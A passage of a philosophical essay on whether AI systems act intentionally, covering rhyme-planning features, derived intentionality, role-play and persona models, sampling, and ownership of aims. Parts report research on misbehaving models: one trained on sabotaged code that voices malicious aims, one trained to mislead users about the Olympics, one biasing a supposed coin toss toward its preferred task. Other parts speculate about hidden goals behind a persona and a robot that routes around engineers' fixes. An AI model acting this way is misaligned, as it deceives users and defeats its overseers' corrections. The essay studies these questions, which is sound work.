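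The points about goals and memory don't seem decisive. Employees pursue goals that a manager has set, and a patient who can't form lasting new memories can still make a cup of tea on purpose. Instability is a better objection, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the most serious. One reply they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. That may be enough for intentional action, because an intention to fix a bug only has to last until the bug is fixed. But if rewording the request made the agent abandon the repair halfway through, there would be much less reason to say that it had intended to fix the bug.

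Goldstein and Levinstein expect research on models' internals to help, since scientists have far better access to a model's workings than to a person's. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that it can settle such questions on its own. Their main example concerning intention comes from the philosopher Iwan Williams, who compared the rhyme features with Bratman's account. Williams found that the features can represent a word well in advance, can have abstract content, and plausibly have the function of making the text conform to them. But they don't seem to involve full commitment, because a candidate the model has not selected can keep influencing the line. For example, a model that has selected "hat" may still write a line that would suit "cat".

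Friedman and Duede reply that people do this too. Someone who intends to take the lift may wait near the stairs in case it is out of service, and keeping a plan B open doesn't make them less committed to plan A. So the same internal finding could indicate weak commitment or sensible planning. They want researchers to observe models in many different circumstances, using tests that a system without the ability in question would almost certainly fail. In the rhyme example, researchers could forbid "hat" when the line is half written. A model with "cat" as a real plan B should then finish the line smoothly. If "cat" was only leftover activity, the model should do no better than if it had started looking for a rhyme at that point.

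They draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through an electric field, and scientists first studied how the fish process signals by applying signals to the whole body. The scientists later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey disturbs only a small part of the field. When they applied signals that did the same, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

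Friedman and Duede also think researchers can answer many practical questions about models, such as when to trust them, without deciding whether they have mental states. That may be true of trust, but behavioral tests can't settle whether a model has intentions, because a good enough copy of a person could behave as if it had them in every situation researchers thought to test. Internal evidence can at least suggest which situations to try. The model's working for the cosine problem looked like ordinary arithmetic, but by tracing the model's features, the researchers found that the 0.8 came from the user's answer. When they changed that answer, the working changed too.

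## Whose intention a copied act expresses

Suppose engineers test version B, the lift robot trained on recordings, and find that it does hold out its arm to get people aboard. It lowers the arm when someone outside waves the lift on, and it copes with obstacles that nobody in the recordings faced. The act has a purpose, but it isn't obvious whose. The people in the recordings wanted to be considerate, the company wanted a robot that tenants would like, and a building manager may have told the robot to look after visitors. If a language model controls the arm, it may be playing a polite porter. Or the purpose may be the robot's own.

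More than one of these answers can be right. When a clerk posts a letter for a manager, both of them intend it to arrive. So showing that the company intended the person to get in doesn't rule out that the robot intended it too.

### Borrowed meaning and borrowed purposes

A printed notice that the doors are closing is about the doors only because people wrote it and can read it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original, or intrinsic, intentionality if it is about something without depending on anyone else's interpretation. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the difference with two errors. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only faulty, because the reading means nothing to it.

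Purposes can be derived in the same way. A door closer is there to keep out draughts because someone fitted it for that.

The people in the recordings help explain why version B holds doors, but the case for treating the act as theirs is weak. They intended to help other passengers in other lifts, and never thought of the person now running with boxes. They also can't change what the robot does by changing their minds, since it would still put out its arm even if they all came to think it rude to hold up a lift.

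*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a chatbot's output has meaning because designers built the system to produce true and relevant sentences, just as a thermostat's makers built it to display the temperature. The essay rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's view that names in the output refer to people because the chatbot picked them up from earlier writers, as people pick up names from each other. It argues that training uses the writers' posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant.

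The counting comparison goes too far, because a network that predicts Kant's next sentence well has probably picked up something of what he meant, whereas counting his "and"s requires no understanding of him. The essay is more convincing when it argues that a general intention can apply to a particular person nobody had in mind. In its example, a father and son are both named Samuel and share an email account. If their bank's computer wrote to "Samuel", the name would refer to only one of them, although no employee had either in mind. A company can likewise intend its robot to help whoever turns up, which includes this person. The building manager has a similar claim, and a stronger one if the instruction was more specific.

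### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a library, which passes on what its authors meant without meaning anything itself. This view implies that a model's output can have only derivative meaning.

New sentences look like a problem for the view, because a photocopier never produces any. Lederman and Mahowald answer with an imaginary program that replaces each name in a human sentence with another name drawn at random. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but makes sense. The words get their meaning from earlier writers, and the sentence gets its structure from the original. If a program drew every word at random and happened to print a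 sentence, that sentence would mean no more than marks the wind had made in sand. Language models are more like the name-swapping program, since they reliably produce intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and later went to the guillotine. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no author had used it for him before. Lederman and Mahowald also propose a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that the things it names are new too.

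They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give such a name its meaning.

| Whose intention | How it might help | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated the model's replies in training | Their ratings tie its words to human goals | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| Designers | A thermometer's makers intend every reading to state a temperature, even one nobody has thought of | A team might build the same model only to score how probable sentences are |
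| The user | The user means the name to refer to whoever the text describes | A random prompt could happen to contain the same request |
| The reader | The reader takes the name to mean Robespierre | A reader can also make sense of marks the wind left in sand |

Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the bibliotechnist's best option. But each objection removes one group's intention and leaves the others in place. If the prompt is random, for example, the designers may still have meant the model to write meaningful text. To remove them all, we have to imagine a model that was built only to score sentences, received a random prompt, and wrote an answer nobody will read. In that case, it is much less obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

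A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it will answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has intentions if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions, though they don't claim that the view is true. Suppose someone is 30% confident in interpretationism. They think the new names raise the probability that models have intentions from 50% to 90% if interpretationism is true, and leave it at 10% if it is false. Their overall confidence then rises from 22% to 34%.

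None of the people whose writing the model learned from intended "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, so if the model has that intention, it didn't copy the intention ready-made from anyone.

### A part without an actor

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed that a chatbot's apparent intentions belong to a character. They were mainly describing base models. A developer would write the opening of a script in which a helpful assistant talks to a user, and the model would continue it. They argued that the model has no beliefs, goals or true voice of its own, and that a dialogue agent acts, but not for itself.

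Shanahan and colleagues compared the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a user might ask a chatbot to think of an object, then give up and ask for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never chosen one. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a hidden note would fix this, and many current assistants do write out private reasoning before they answer. The rhyme experiments also show that a model can settle on a word before writing it.

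Shevlin (2026) objects in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. An improviser's character sounds angry because the improviser intends it to. If nobody with intentions plays a chatbot's character, something else must explain why people can predict the chatbot so well by treating the character as having beliefs and aims.

One possible explanation is that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can be striking although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits base models, which shift between voices, better than assistants, which keep a steady character while they search the web and cooperate with other agents. Shevlin prefers to treat assistants as minimal agents with belief-like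 and desire-like states. Their steadiness does need explaining, but the character's aims might explain it by controlling the output, without a second set of aims behind them.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, while it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, people who talk to an AI assistant are mostly dealing with this character, and its traits largely determine what the system does.

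The best evidence comes from training with odd side effects. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if training also teaches the model what sort of character the Assistant is, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. If training only taught the model what to write in each situation, its views on humanity shouldn't have changed. Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for the flaws, which fits this explanation well. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

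Studies of the models' internals also provide evidence. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Other researchers found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and that already existed in the base models. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because the parts of a network that survive from its early training may be the easiest to interpret.

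They leave open whether anything besides the persona has aims. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine and every aim belongs to a character running on it. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called a router selects which character to run.

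Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system still reliably misleads its users. The intention to mislead is the developers' if they wanted the denial, but it may not be anyone's if they only rewarded it by accident.

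Marks and colleagues also describe a test in which text written in the user's voice said that a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. When asked to continue the text, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

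The Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The model itself might have acquired those preferences, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a bare request for a poem about cats, outside the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file, which counts against the idea of a hidden schemer behind the persona. But networks can learn to pursue goals from rewards without any human examples, as some Go programs have, so heavier reward training could create goals outside the persona.

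### When a character's choice has real effects

In the play, Hamlet intentionally stabs someone hiding behind a curtain. The actor playing Hamlet stabs nobody, but does intentionally thrust a prop sword. Hamlet's aims shape the performance, but the actor's aims control it, so the actor would stop on noticing that someone had swapped the prop for a real sword.

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder. The folder is gone even if a character the assistant was playing made the choice. Shanahan and colleagues conceded that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot".

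Real effects aren't enough to make the deletion intentional, since an actor can break a door by accident while slamming it in character. But they do mean that the character's aim has to guide responses to what actually happens. A novelist decides whether a character's plan succeeds, whereas an assistant has to read the computer's reply and, if the deletion fails, notice that the folder is still there and try something else. We can test for this aim as we would for any other, for instance by checking whether the assistant leaves the folder alone when there is already enough space. If it does, and no other aim would have overridden this one, there is little point in saying that the aim belongs only to the character.

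If something else could override the character's aim, we would need to know what was in control at the time to tell whose intention the act expresses. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character call for higher pay for actors. That speech expresses the actor's intention, whatever Hamlet would have wanted.

List's view of free will suggests a way to identify whose intention an act expresses when no other aim controls it. List holds that free will belongs to a person, not to the brain that makes the person's choices possible. Likewise, it would belong to an AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it. The same could be true of intentions, which would then belong to the working assistant, including its instructions, tools and adopted persona.

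### Sampling and choosing

Keshet denies that a language model can own what it does. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments.
2. Taking on commitments requires original intentionality and the ability to regard one's acts as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both original intentionality and this ability.

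Keshet concludes that they are not morally responsible.

The first premise explains why we blame someone for a deliberate lie but not for harm they cause during a seizure. But it is about responsibility, and intentional action may require less. A toddler, for example, can throw a spoon on purpose without being responsible for it. The second premise is similarly limited, because Keshet defends it as an account of commitment, not of everything done on purpose. The third mostly defines "free will", and it allows a free act to be fully determined by its causes. So even if the argument succeeds, a language model might still act intentionally.

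The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which Keshet supports by pointing out that a sampling program draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities. Keshet is right that this randomness makes the output vary without making the system an author, but it doesn't rule out authorship either. Engineers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, *T*, which makes each option's chance proportional to p^(1/T), where *p* is the probability the network gave it. For example, if the network gives "extend arm" 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes their chances to 0.75 and 0.25.

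| Temperature | Chance of extending the arm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| Close to 0 | Practically 100% |

The network does the same thing in every row, and engineers can remove the random draw, so the draw can't be the reason if the network isn't choosing. People can also use chance and still be responsible for what they do. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide between two films still goes to the cinema on purpose.

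Keshet adds that models learn only statistical patterns, since they train on human text and never on their own samples. Base models do train this way, but reinforcement learning trains assistants on text they have sampled. A simple training target also doesn't limit a network to simple patterns. The Othello network, for example, computed the state of the board from lists of moves.

Another argument is that symbols defined only by other symbols can't mean anything to the system that uses them. Keshet thinks adding images helps only slightly, because models that take in images often make little use of them. But Keshet allows that original intentionality may be a physical property. If it is, some physical difference between brains and networks must explain why only brains have it. If that difference is contact with the world, a robot with a camera and an arm has at least some such contact.

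Keshet sees no evidence that models own their acts. The experiment in which a model disowned the word "bread" is some evidence that they do, although researchers could also trick the model into accepting the word. A better example for Keshet's view is a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking them, without reconciling the two. A person who did this all the time would have no real commitment to keeping promises. But a commitment can also be narrow. A coding agent that sets out to fix a bug, sees a test fail and goes back to work is still applying the standard that its first attempt failed to meet. It is committed to fixing the bug in at least that limited sense, even if what it says about promises shows no commitment to keeping them.

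### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a standard that starts from living things. They hold that an autonomous agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what counts as good or bad for it depends on what it needs to keep going.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings and adjusts them by its own norms.

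A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It builds its own membrane, sugar keeps it alive, and it changes direction to get more.

People also meet the conditions as minds. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that sustains itself by acting. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper, and that struggle helps them remain a philosopher.

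Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first condition because people maintain it, and the second because its training goals came from outside. It partly fails the third because it only responds to prompts, although tools and its ability to build on its own output make it less passive. They call it a "library-that-talks". Its behaviour is structured like purposeful behaviour because it learned from people who had purposes, but it does not care whether it reaches a goal.

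This seems right about self-maintenance, since nothing a chatbot writes in an ordinary conversation keeps its network in existence. It is less clear that acting on purpose requires self-maintenance. Few people would say that the bacterium swims towards sugar *on purpose*, so meeting the conditions isn't enough for intentional action. To show that the conditions are necessary, we would have to explain why a system that picks suitable means to a result, and stops when the result is secure, still doesn't intend it. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that the result doesn't matter to the system. If "matter" means that the system's survival depends on the result, much of what people do on purpose doesn't matter to them either. If it means that the result fits who they are, an assistant with a stable character may come closer to meeting this condition than the comparison with a library suggests.

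Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it to. But they describe newer reasoning models that check and revise their own work, so this point applies mainly to older chatbots.

### Aims that came from someone else

List rejects the idea that an intention can't be an agent's own if it originated outside the agent. Nobody controls everything that formed their character, and judges ask only whether a defendant could choose and was in control of the act.

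An agent has control, in List's sense, when its mental state makes the difference to what it does. A committee member who intends to vote yes would still raise an arm if the circumstances were slightly different, but wouldn't without that intention. List also requires that the agent have alternatives, but only at the level at which we describe it as choosing. A deterministic program can therefore have alternatives, as can a person whose brain obeys deterministic laws. A choice can also be predictable. List's friends can predict that List will order a non-alcoholic drink, but List still chooses it.

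Whether a given AI system meets these conditions depends on how it works. List quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who say that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", and takes a similar approach to agency. If treating a system as an agent explains it much better than describing its algorithm does, that is evidence that it is an agent. This evidence is weaker for a system that copies agents, because a good copy will fit the same explanation whatever produces its behaviour. A more demanding test is to look for a state that makes the difference to the system's behaviour, which researchers can do by altering states inside the network.

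Dennett imagined someone who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry and protect their capsule. The robot's aims would derive from the sleeper's. But natural selection built people in much the same way, as vehicles for their genes, so if the robot's aims are derived because of their origins, human aims are derived too. One can reply that genes, unlike the sleeper, don't want anything, so human aims can't derive from theirs. That difference is real, but it is a strange reason to say that people own their aims. It would imply that a child whose parents deliberately raised her to love music owns that love less than a child who came to it by chance.

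Whether a person can reconsider an aim and give it up seems more important than where the aim came from. The child can ask whether she still enjoys playing and stop if she doesn't, though she will judge this by other things she cares about, which also came from somewhere. Version B can't drop its aim of getting people aboard unless its engineers retrain it. An assistant falls between the two, because it can weigh an instruction against other values it has acquired and refuse to follow it.

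### Ownership and responsibility

If the robot itself intends to get people aboard, engineers have to fix unwanted behaviour differently. In version A, removing a bad rule stops the behaviour it causes, but a robot with its own aim might find another way to achieve it, such as pressing the door-open button if engineers lock its arm.

The robot may not deserve blame even if the intention is its own. List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think in moral terms. Great apes, for example, probably choose freely in List's sense without being morally responsible.

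Even if the intention is the system's own, the people involved are not excused. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions because the system can't bear any, but they could be fully responsible even if it could. A dog may bite on purpose, and its owner is still at fault for leaving the gate open. People are also answerable for some results that nobody intended. Suppose the robot puts its arm out to hold the door for a visitor and breaks another passenger's wrist, and the company never tested how hard the arm swings. The company should have tested it whether or not the robot was holding the door on purpose.
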